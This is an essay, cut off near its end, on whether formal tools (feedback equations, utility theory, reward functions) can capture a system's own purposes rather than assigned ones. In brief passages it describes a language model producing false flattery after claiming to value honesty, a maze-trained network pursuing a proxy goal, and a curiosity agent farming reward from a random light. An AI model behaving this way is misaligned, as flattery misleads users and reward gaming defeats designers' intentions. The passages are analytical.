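# Can mathematics represent intention and value as a system's own, and not only as objectives assigned from outside?

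## What it means for a purpose to be a system's own

A target-seeking torpedo steers by signals from its target, such as the noise of a ship's propellers, so it turns when the ship turns. An engineer can describe this with a short equation that treats the ship's position as a goal and the torpedo's deviation from the right course as an error. Economists similarly describe a shopper as maximizing some quantity, and computer scientists train programs by giving them numerical rewards. In each case the mathematics contains an objective, meaning whatever someone describes the system as pursuing, but it is much less clear whose objective it is. The navy wants the ship sunk, but that doesn't establish whether the torpedo has any goal beyond the navy's. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have argued for some eighty years over whether any mathematics could settle that question.

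An objective is assigned if a designer, user or observer fixes it and nothing in the system's own organisation does. It is the system's own if the system itself can succeed or fail by it, regardless of who is describing the system. Everyone agrees that torpedoes have assigned objectives. The dispute is over whether a formal description can ever capture a system's own objective.

### The 1943 definition

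The modern argument starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Steam-engine governors and thermostats had long worked this way. The new step was to apply the same analysis to animals and people.

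Rosenblueth and colleagues studied what goes into an object, what comes out and how the two are related, leaving aside its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any externally detectable change of an object relative to its surroundings. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, the final condition is being where its target ship is.

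On this definition, the torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful". A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, because someone can fire it at random, and people build roulette wheels specifically to behave without purpose.

The three men were most interested in purposeful behaviours that run on negative feedback, where the size of the remaining error controls the action and the action reduces the error. They called these teleological, from the Greek word for an end. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but too fast for feedback, because information about the frog's movements cannot arrive in time to change the strike. A cat chasing a mouse uses both feedback and prediction, running towards where the mouse is going to be.

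A toy version of the mathematics is enough to follow the later dispute. Let *e* be the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of a distant ship, and suppose that at each step the torpedo turns back by *k* times that angle. Then

new *e* = *e* − *k* × *e* = (1 − *k*) × *e*.

With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the torpedo settles on its course. With *k* = 2.5, the same error becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75. The torpedo overshoots to one side, then further to the other, and misses.

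Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised this failure in human patients. Someone with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, may show no obvious disturbance at rest. But when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, repeats Wiener's recollection that the idea began when he asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such uncontrolled oscillation, and that Rosenblueth answered at once that doctors knew it as purpose tremor. This counts in favour of the approach, because an idea about machines had led to a specific hypothesis about a part of the brain.

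"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, yet it calls some machines "intrinsically" purposeful. The two are in tension because an observer supplies the interpretation. The paper acknowledges the difficulty and concedes that its definition is vague, but argues that a person's purposes are physiological facts. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate instructions. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what goes on inside a person, which the paper's method had excluded.

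### What else the definition lets in

Critics first attacked the definition for being too broad. In 1950, Taylor went through it term by term in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Nahas reports two of his counterexamples. Under the definition, a roulette wheel is purposeful if it is weighted so that it tends to stop at one number. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January is also purposeful, because it has reached a definite correlation in time with another event.

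Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), largely accepting the first result. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and the weighted roulette as examples. The revised classification is consistent, but it gives up much of what distinguished the torpedo.

The philosopher Hans Jonas took the point further in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (*Social Research*, 1953). He argued that if a goal is just the final condition in which a process comes to rest, then every process in nature is purposeful and has the same goal, maximum entropy. In that state, energy has spread out as evenly as it can and nothing further happens.

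A cooling cup of coffee illustrates the objection. Suppose the coffee is 60 degrees hotter than the room and the gap shrinks by a tenth each minute. The gap goes from 60 to 54 to 48.6 degrees, following the equation new gap = (1 − 0.1) × gap. This is the torpedo's equation with a different letter. The coffee moves towards a definite relation with another object, the room, at a rate that depends on the remaining gap. It even supplies its own energy, which was the 1943 test for active behaviour.

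A defender of the torpedo can answer that it has a sensor whose faint signal steers a much more powerful motor, while nothing in the cup measures anything. This is a good answer, and some later accounts of purpose start from something like it. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not use it, because they insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act alone, without studying the structure of the thing that acts. On that view, the cup and the torpedo differ only in how complicated their paths are.

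### Whose failure it is

Jonas's other argument, about failure, goes deeper. A torpedo that misses its target fails at our goal, while the patient with the tremor fails at his own when he spills his water. He was thirsty and trying to drink, which is why the swinging of his hand is a misfortune for him and why anyone calls him a patient.

The toy equation does not represent this difference. It describes the torpedo equally well with *k* = 2.5 and *k* = 0.5, and nothing in it marks either value as a malfunction. The navy would call *k* = 2.5 a malfunction, while a saboteur who had tampered with the steering would call it a success, and the equation is consistent with both judgments.

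One could object that the torpedo does have a standard of its own, *e*, because the mechanism acts to reduce *e* whatever the navy or the saboteur may think. Jonas would have to grant that the quantity exists, but he would deny that a large *e* is bad *for the torpedo*. A bathroom scale also registers a quantity, and a high reading is not bad for the scale.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on feedback devices from water clocks to cybernetics, opens with an opposing example from Rosenblueth and Wiener. A car is following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls.

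Whether a purpose is a system's own may make no difference to predicting where the car will go. Jonas's discussion of a ship's pilot, which Nahas reconstructs, shows what the prediction leaves out. The pilot corrects the ship's course much as a servomechanism (a machine that steers itself by feedback) would. But he holds the course only as a means to a further end, which the feedback description omits. If he is merely following orders, he is acting as a robot, and the purpose belongs to his commander. The same question then arises about the commander. On Jonas's view, the chain stops only at what he called "ultimate concerns", the ends by which people live.

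So the two sides are partly answering different questions. If the man on the road jumps clear, both cars have missed him, and the human driver has failed at something he was trying to do. We cannot tell from the matching paths whether the automatic car has failed at anything, or whether only whoever set it going has.

Jonas distinguished serving a purpose, which any tool can do, from carrying one out. To carry out a purpose, he thought, a system needs something between its input and its output that gives it a reason to respond at all. He thought machines lack this but living things have it, because they have to keep acting in order to go on existing. He also held that we can recognise such purposes only because we are alive ourselves and know them from within. This is the weakest part of his case, because it provides no method for resolving disagreement about unclear cases and offers little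 to anyone who wants a test that does not begin from human experience.

Of questions of mechanism and purpose, Jonas wrote in 1951, "Mathematics cannot decide them, indeed does not pronounce on them at all." But his arguments show only that one simple formalism, applied from the outside, cannot distinguish a system's own failure from what someone else counts as failure. A formalism that described the system's organisation might do better. Jonas himself describes living things as systems whose activity keeps them in existence, which seems like something a mathematician could at least try to formalise.

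### The basic vocabulary

Later formalisms are richer than a steering equation, and they share a few terms. An *agent* is a system that takes in information and acts on its surroundings. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does, or how likely it is to do it, after each history of inputs. A thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

A *preference* ranks one option above another, as when someone would rather have tea than coffee. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. The numbers are derived from preferences the agent already has. A *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the long-run sum of those numbers. Here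 the numbers usually come first, because the designer chooses them before the agent has any settled behaviour to describe.

*Intention* has two senses. It can mean a commitment to a plan, as when a woman who intends to fly to Rome on Friday turns down a dinner at home that evening. It can also mean the reason for which someone acts, as when she opens a window to let out smoke, knowing that she will also let in the cold. *Intentionality*, despite the similar spelling, has a different meaning: a mental state's property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but involves no plan or act.

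Intentionality is also a problem for the 1943 definition. Nahas recalls an example from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who pointed out in 1918 that an animal or a person can hunt for a pin that isn't there. The search is about a pin and is clearly purposeful, but there is no pin for the searcher to reach a definite correlation with, and no signals can come from a goal that doesn't exist.

### Describing a value and having one

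*Value* here means what matters to a system or what is good. People often confuse the claim that a formula correctly describes a value with the claim that having the formula gives a system that value.

An economist can accurately describe a man's preference for tea over coffee by assigning 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and can use these numbers to predict what he will order. An engineer could copy the same numbers into a vending machine's memory and program it to dispense whichever drink has the higher number. The machine would reliably dispense tea, but it would not follow that tea matters to the machine. The man does not need the numbers, or even the concept of utility, to like tea.

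Either claim can therefore be true without the other, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Showing that a program's choices fit a utility function supports the claim about description. Showing that the program has a value of its own takes a further argument, which Jonas thought the cyberneticists had skipped. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a formula fails to describe a value because it does not create one.

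### Three questions for any formalism

The dispute over the torpedo leaves three questions that anyone can put to a formal account of goals or values.

1. What fixed the objective: a designer, an observer, a history, or the system's own organisation?
2. Does the formalism single out one objective, or as many as the observer likes?
3. Can the system be wrong by its own standard?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees shows why it matters what fixed an objective. A manufacturer built the device and a householder chose the temperature, so few people would call the objective the thermostat's own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a harder case, because nobody designed it or chose an objective for it. If it has an objective, that objective comes from a long history of natural selection and from the way the bacterium's parts now work together, and it is not obvious that this history is a less external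 source than an engineer would be.

The thermostat is also the simplest example of a system whose behaviour fits more than one objective. We could say it aims to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that it aims to keep its own sensor at 20 degrees. Ordinarily both descriptions fit. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes, which favours the second description. But the candle does not rule out a third, that the thermostat aims to keep a metal strip bent at a certain angle.

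The difference between a person and a torpedo is clearest in cases of error. A man who resolves to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette has fallen short of his own standard, even if no one else knows or cares. Whether a bacterium can fail in this way is an open question. If it swims toward a chemical it cannot digest, one biologist may call this the bacterium's mistake, while another may say that only biologists have a notion of what the bacterium ought to do.

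Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are difficult on all three counts. Engineers train such a model to predict text and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. They choose the training procedure, but no one writes down the resulting values as a formula. The finished model may produce a statement that it values honesty and then produce false flattery in its next reply. Both the company that made it and the user can call this a failure. The model has also failed by a standard of its own only if it has such a standard, and its statement that it values honesty is itself a product of the training.

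## Utility: a number derived from preferences

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences and prove that if these fit together in certain ways, numbers can summarize them. People often suppose instead that decision theory gives an agent its goals, as an engineer gives a program something to maximize, and computer science encourages this view. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists utility functions alongside reward functions and loss functions (which measure a program's error during training) as "mechanisms for defining goals and guiding optimization". That description fits many machine-learning systems, but not utility as decision theorists derive it.

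Daniel Bernoulli's older theory, from 1738, was closer to the popular idea. He proposed that a gambler should maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth, which explains why a poor man should be more careful with a coin than a rich man. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that this rule has everyone maximizing the same function. It seems better to let each person have her own, but few people could report their utility function. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by showing how to work out the function from a person's preferences between pairs of options.

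### The theorem

The options are lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize, and a prize can itself be a ticket for another lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs four conditions on a person's preferences:

1. Completeness: for any two options, she likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first.
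2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, then she likes a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise at least as much as one that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise.

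Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of probability × *u* over its prizes. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way equals *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *a* is positive. A theorem showing that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by certain numbers is called a representation theorem.

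Suppose a woman prefers a week by the sea (A) to a week in the mountains (B), and the mountains to a week at home (C). We ask her about lotteries and find that she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a 0.7 chance of the sea, with home otherwise. If we set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0, we have no choice about the third number:

*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can now use the numbers to predict choices we haven't asked her about. A coin toss between the sea and the mountains has an expected utility of 0.85, so she should prefer it to a 0.8 chance of the sea with home otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The function 10*u* + 5 predicts the same choices. It gives the holidays 15, 12 and 5, and the two lotteries 13.5 and 13, so the coin toss still ranks higher. But if we square the original numbers, giving 1, 0.49 and 0, the holidays keep their order while the coin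 toss drops to 0.745, below the other lottery's 0.8.

On every permitted scale, the utility of the mountains is seven tenths of the way from that of home to that of the sea. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. So we can't say that she places no value on a week at home, or that the sea is worth 1.43 times as much to her as the mountains, because on the second scale the ratio is 1.25. We also can't compare her numbers with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two people who share every preference, although one finds some options excellent and others torture while the other finds nothing very good. This is a serious gap for a report on value, because the same utility function fits both people and doesn't represent how much anything matters to either of them.

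Independence is the condition people are best known for breaking. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. If both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the change affects both options equally. No utility function on amounts of money fits both choices. A common defence is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing otherwise. Listing it as a separate outcome removes the conflict with Independence, but the same move causes trouble later.

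Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences too. If a woman would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, she thinks rain is more likely. If her preferences meet Savage's conditions, they determine a single probability function for her beliefs and a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. The conditions require her to have preferences about acts that no one could perform, such as one that brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which rests on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, avoids such acts by letting her rank propositions, including propositions about what she does. But in his theory, the same preferences can fit two pairs of beliefs and utilities that differ even on which of two events is more likely.

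### Summary or measurement

*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts a behaviouristic reading of utilities, on which they merely represent preferences, with a mentalistic one, on which they are psychologically real. Economists mostly favour the first and philosophers the second. Many economists also define preference in terms of choice, so that preferring the sea to the mountains just means choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds instead that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a person's judgement that one option is better than another once she has taken everything relevant into account.

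There are positions in between. Buchak separates two questions: whether preferences define utility, and whether utility is psychologically real. Functionalists, who identify mental states by what those states do, can answer yes to both.

The theorem does not settle the dispute without a further premise, which Lyle Zynda isolated and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* labels the Reality Condition. It says that if we can represent someone as having certain beliefs and utilities, then she really has them. Zynda objected that other representations fit the same preferences. We could say that the woman's strength of belief in an outcome is the square of its probability, so that she believes in the sea to degree 0.49 and in home to degree 0.09, and that she takes square roots before she averages. Described this way, her beliefs break the laws of probability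 and she does not maximize expected utility as theorists define it, yet she makes all the same choices. The ordinary representation is simpler, which is a reason to use it but doesn't show that it describes her mind.

It is also unclear what a real utility would measure. The woman's 0.7 might mean that she likes the mountains nearly as much as the sea, or that she likes them less and hates to gamble. According to *Expected utility* (2002), a survey of the theory, Savage warned against confusing the new function with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow called a measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Anyone who treats 0.7 as the strength of a desire must explain how to separate it from her attitude to risk.

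If utility is only a summary, we can infer very little from an agent's having a utility function about whether it has values of its own. The vending machine that always dispenses tea has a utility function, at least over its two drinks. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, counts this breadth as an advantage of the behavioural reading. Researchers have usefully applied the theory to rats and pigeons, and it can cover any consistent chooser without an account of how its mind works. But if preference is choice, nobody can choose wrongly by the standard of their own preferences. The man who resolves to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette has shown that he preferred to smoke, though his choices may be inconsistent over time.

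On the mentalistic reading he can, because his evaluation is separate from his act of lighting the cigarette. Utility would then measure something plausibly his own. But we need evidence for the evaluation beyond the fact that the numbers fit. Thoma adds that the preferences in decision theory are implausibly detailed. People ordinarily just want coffee, but decision theory requires preferences about coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for a flatmate. She thinks people often act for good reasons without having any such mental states, and would use the behavioural reading to infer the coarser desires they do have. Her argument counts against treating utility itself as what a person values, but utilities could still be evidence of it.

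The meaning of the advice to maximize expected utility also depends on the reading. Buchak distinguishes "given your utility function, maximize its expectation" from "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Only the second makes sense on the summary reading, because the woman has no inner quantity to consult. It requires her to be consistent, and she could comply by changing what she wants.

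### Acting from commitment

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen argued that describing a person takes more than one ranking. He suggested three: one for her narrow self-interest, one that also includes her sympathies, such as her distress at someone else's suffering, and one for her commitments, which can require her to act against her interests even when those include her sympathies. For example, a civil servant might resign because she will not sign a false report, though she expects to be poorer and unhappier and has no particular victim in mind. Sen would say that she acted from commitment and against her preference, while an economist who infers preferences from choices must say that she preferred to resign.

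Hausman's account offers the best reply. If a preference reflects everything she considers relevant, it includes her refusal to lie, and she resigned because she judged that better on balance. The mathematics can represent this, because the four conditions don't require preferences to be selfish, and we can list "I keep my job and have signed a false report" as a different outcome from just keeping the job. Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent, because almost any act has some small chance of violating them.

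I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the theorem, but it gives up the distinction that interested Sen. A second civil servant might resign from the same post because she is afraid of being caught. With suitable outcomes, both women could rank their options the same way, though only one acted on a principle. Utility alone would not capture this difference, because it represents the ranking without the reasons for it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a richer formalism, in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option, and it could distinguish the two women.

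### Preferences with gaps

Some people cannot rank every pair of options. For example, someone might think hard about whether it is better to teach two more people to read or to enable two more people to reach the age of sixty, and still have no answer. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it unrealistic to assume that people can always compare options.

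In the holiday example, the woman might be less decided. She prefers the mountains to any lottery with less than a 0.5 chance of the sea, and prefers any lottery with more than a 0.8 chance to the mountains. Between those values she can't rank the two, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between the mountains and a 0.6 chance of the sea, she ought to prefer a 0.65 chance to the mountains, since it is better than a 0.6 chance. Yet she can't rank the 0.65 chance against the mountains either.

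We need a set of utility functions, not just one, to describe her preferences. We keep the sea at 1 and home at 0, and include a function for every value of the mountains from 0.5 to 0.8. She prefers one option to another when every function in the set assigns the first a higher value. The width of this range is a fact about her, so an observer who reported only 0.7 for the mountains would describe her wrongly.

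The mathematics does not determine her choice when the functions disagree. Under a cautious rule that compares the worst case for each option, she picks the 0.6 lottery, because the mountains might be worth only 0.5. Under a rule that gives the best and worst cases equal weight, she picks the mountains, at 0.65. Her preferences are the same both times, so the rule adds something they don't contain. Eckersley proposes objectives with gaps for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, and one of his suggestions for a deadlock is that the system ask a human supervisor. The supervisor then assigns the missing part of the objective.

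An economist of the behavioural school can deny that there are any gaps, because the woman has to go somewhere or stay at home, and whichever she does is what she preferred. But she might decide by tossing a coin, and it would be odd to say that her choice then revealed how much she likes mountains. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and accept gaps as long as she could fill them without breaking the other conditions. Each function in her set shows one way to do it. This view seems right to me, though it gives her no reason to fill the gaps one way rather than another.

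### Sure losses

The best-known argument that preferences should satisfy these conditions concerns transitivity. A man prefers coffee to cocoa, tea to coffee and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers. He starts with cocoa and pays for coffee, then for tea, then for cocoa again. He is now three pence poorer and holds the drink he began with. A trader could repeat this until the man ran out of money, which is why philosophers call the argument a money pump.

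The argument limits the form of his preferences but puts almost no limit on their content. The trader cannot exploit a man who ranks a burnt dinner above a good one and a good one above none, or a man who ranks cruelty above kindness, as long as the ranking is consistent.

Still, the money pump comes closer than anything else in the theory to showing that an agent has failed by its own standard. The man ends up worse off by his own preferences, because he would rather have cocoa and three pence than cocoa alone. He could foresee the whole sequence and refuse the first swap, though philosophers have revised the argument to deal with people who look ahead. Or he could say that cocoa when he could have had tea is a different option from cocoa when he could have had coffee, which would remove the cycle. The philosopher John Broome accepts that if the alternatives really affect how someone sees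 an option, its description should reflect this.

Any preferences can satisfy the four conditions, though, if we redescribe the outcomes enough. This is related to the proof that one can read almost any behaviour as optimal. To find a fault, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes can count, and the conditions do not settle that. The man can decide for himself, and if he admits that a cup of cocoa is the same to him whatever else was on the menu, he has made a mistake by his own account. If a vending machine cycled through its drinks, we would have to decide which differences can count.

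### Where the preferences come from

Utility is derived from preferences rather than assigned, but it is only as much the agent's own as those preferences are. Suppose two brothers rank every holiday, and every lottery over holidays, in the same way. One has loved the sea since childhood, while the other got all his preferences last week from a hypnotist working for a seaside hotel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives them the same utility function. An engineer could also build a machine with the same ranking, and a researcher could recover the function from its choices, as researchers have done with language models. In each case the theorem takes the preferences as given and does not explain how they arose or why a week by the sea should matter to anyone.

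## Reward: a signal chosen by the designer

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, which an engineer usually chooses before training begins.

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the agent receives *r*₁, then *r*₂, then *r*₃ and so on, its return is

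*r*₁ + *γ* × *r*₂ + *γ*² × *r*₃ + …

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Suppose a robot can collect 5 points now or 10 points four steps later. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so the robot should wait. With *γ* = 0.8, it is worth only 4.1, so the robot should take the 5. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and the designer usually chooses it too.

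### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If it is true, a designer can give a machine any goal by finding the right rewards.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*), and a designer can set the reward at each step equal to the rise in utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so someone has to keep a complete record.

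A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal *γ*-indifference. Take two histories and put the same first step *t* in front of both. The condition requires this to multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor *γ*(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*. A shared first step can therefore weaken a preference or erase it, but can never reverse it. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are rewards and discounts such that the utilities obey

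*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

Bowling and colleagues apply this theorem to two situations. In the first, which they call subjective goals, the preferences are the agent's, and it can compute the reward from its own observations. In the second, which they call objective goals, a designer has the preferences and sends the agent a signal. The same equation covers both, with the designer's observations replacing the agent's in the second. The equation can't show whether a goal belongs to an agent, because applying the theorem requires assuming whose preferences they are.

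### A task that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some very simple tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose a cleaning robot goes through the kitchen and then the hall, using either the mop or the vacuum cleaner in each room. Its owner wants it to use both tools but doesn't mind which it uses where.

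Let *K*m and *K*v be the rewards for mopping and vacuuming the kitchen, and *H*m and *H*v the rewards for the hall. Without discounting, the four policies have these returns:

| Kitchen | Hall | Return | Acceptable to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | *K*m + *H*v | Yes |
| Vacuum | Mop | *K*v + *H*m | Yes |
| Mop | Mop | *K*m + *H*m | No |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | *K*v + *H*v | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to *K*m + *K*v + *H*m + *H*v, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both hall rewards by the same factor.

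The owner's preferences break the fifth condition. If the kitchen has been mopped, she wants the hall vacuumed, and if the kitchen has been vacuumed, she wants the hall mopped. One of these first steps reverses any preference she has for the hall on its own, and if she has none, either step creates one.

The designer can easily fix this by including the robot's last-used tool in the state and giving one point for switching tools. So the theorem shows only that a reward may not exist for the original description of the states. This makes it a much weaker objection to the reward hypothesis, although the designer still has to notice what the robot needs to remember.

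To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in small worlds with four states and three actions, and tested for each set whether some reward made exactly its policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their test is efficient and either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in.

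*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule for sets of optimal policies. A Markov reward can only determine which actions are best in each state, and any policy that chooses only among those actions is optimal, whatever probabilities it gives them. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would score just as well.

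A designer could instead give up the single number and use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the cleaning robot, one score could count uses of the mop and another uses of the vacuum cleaner, with a minimum of one for each. But Bowling and colleagues point out that such goals violate at least one of the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) therefore recommends treating reward as one of several languages for goals. A designer who can't rank justice against happiness has to invent a ranking before she can write a reward function.

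### The reward and the goal the system acquires

Even when a reward can express what a designer wants, the trained system may pursue something else.

Another example from Abel and colleagues shows how this is possible. Two policies can differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. If the cleaning robot never enters the cellar, a policy of mopping the cellar and a policy of flooding it earn the same return. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, since both policies lead to the same history. That seems right as long as the cellar door stays shut, but if someone opens it after training, the rewards will not have determined what the robot does there.

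Researchers call the practical version of this problem goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the corner. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded reaching the cheese throughout.

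In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network from the same line of experiments, trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They found that it sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. Eleven channels, or groups of units inside the network, tracked where the cheese was, and by altering these the researchers could partly redirect the mouse towards squares with no cheese. A single goal, whether the designer's or a mistaken substitute, therefore doesn't fully describe the network's behaviour.

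This is a reason not to infer a system's goal from its reward function, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a goal of its own. The mouse in the corner has failed at the designers' task. It has succeeded at something else only if going to the corner is an objective rather than a habit.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Some researchers hope to make goals less dependent on the designer by using intrinsic rewards. "Intrinsic" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Engineers often call a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it internally. In psychology, motivation is intrinsic when someone does something "for its own sake" rather than for an external reward (Barto, Singh and Lewis, *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*).

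We can't distinguish playing a game for fun from working for food by whether the reward signal is internal, because it is internal in both cases. Singh, Lewis and colleagues observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal. Food is outside a monkey, but the reward signal it causes is in the monkey's brain, and the signal's strength depends on how hungry the monkey is. A monkey's enjoyment of a mechanical puzzle also depends partly on something outside the monkey, the puzzle itself.

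An engineer can design a reward that encourages curiosity. In a common type, the agent forecasts what it will observe next and is rewarded for surprise, measured as the squared error of the forecast. If it forecasts a brightness of 0.2 and observes 0.7, its reward is 0.5², or 0.25. Once it has learned to forecast this correctly, the reward falls to zero, so it can get more reward by going somewhere new. The agent therefore explores even though the engineer hasn't rewarded any particular destination.

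Rewarding an agent for its squared prediction error can also produce odd behaviour. If a light comes on at random half the time, the agent's best forecast is 0.5. That forecast is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent earns 0.25 at every step for as long as it watches the light. An engineer who wanted exploration would call this a failure, but it is a success by the reward function, and the agent has no other standard that would make it leave.

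van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe how far such methods can extend a robot's independence. Simple systems find their own way to an assigned goal. More advanced ones also choose sub-goals, practise them and combine the resulting skills. At the highest level, a robot uses signals such as novelty, surprise or its own improvement to discover new goals throughout its life. No designer need have thought of any of these goals, which is a real difference from the vending machine that dispenses tea. But van Lier and colleagues point out that the designer has still assigned such a robot the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible.

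A person's interests also depend on a general curiosity she didn't choose, which is a fair objection to the view that a goal must be entirely self-made. But this doesn't show that the robot's goals are its own, because the robot drops each one as soon as it stops contributing to the assigned total.

### A household agent with an "intrinsic value system"

The confusion is especially clear in a recent simulated household agent. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that would decide what to do when no one had given it a task. They adapted the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten categories of human value into seven: physical security, security of the surroundings, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. They left out power, tradition and universalism, which they thought had no place in the daily life of a single agent at home.

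Each agent has a fixed "persona", a list of seven weights. An action's total gain is

*w*₁ × *g*₁ + *w*₂ × *g*₂ + … + *w*₇ × *g*₇,

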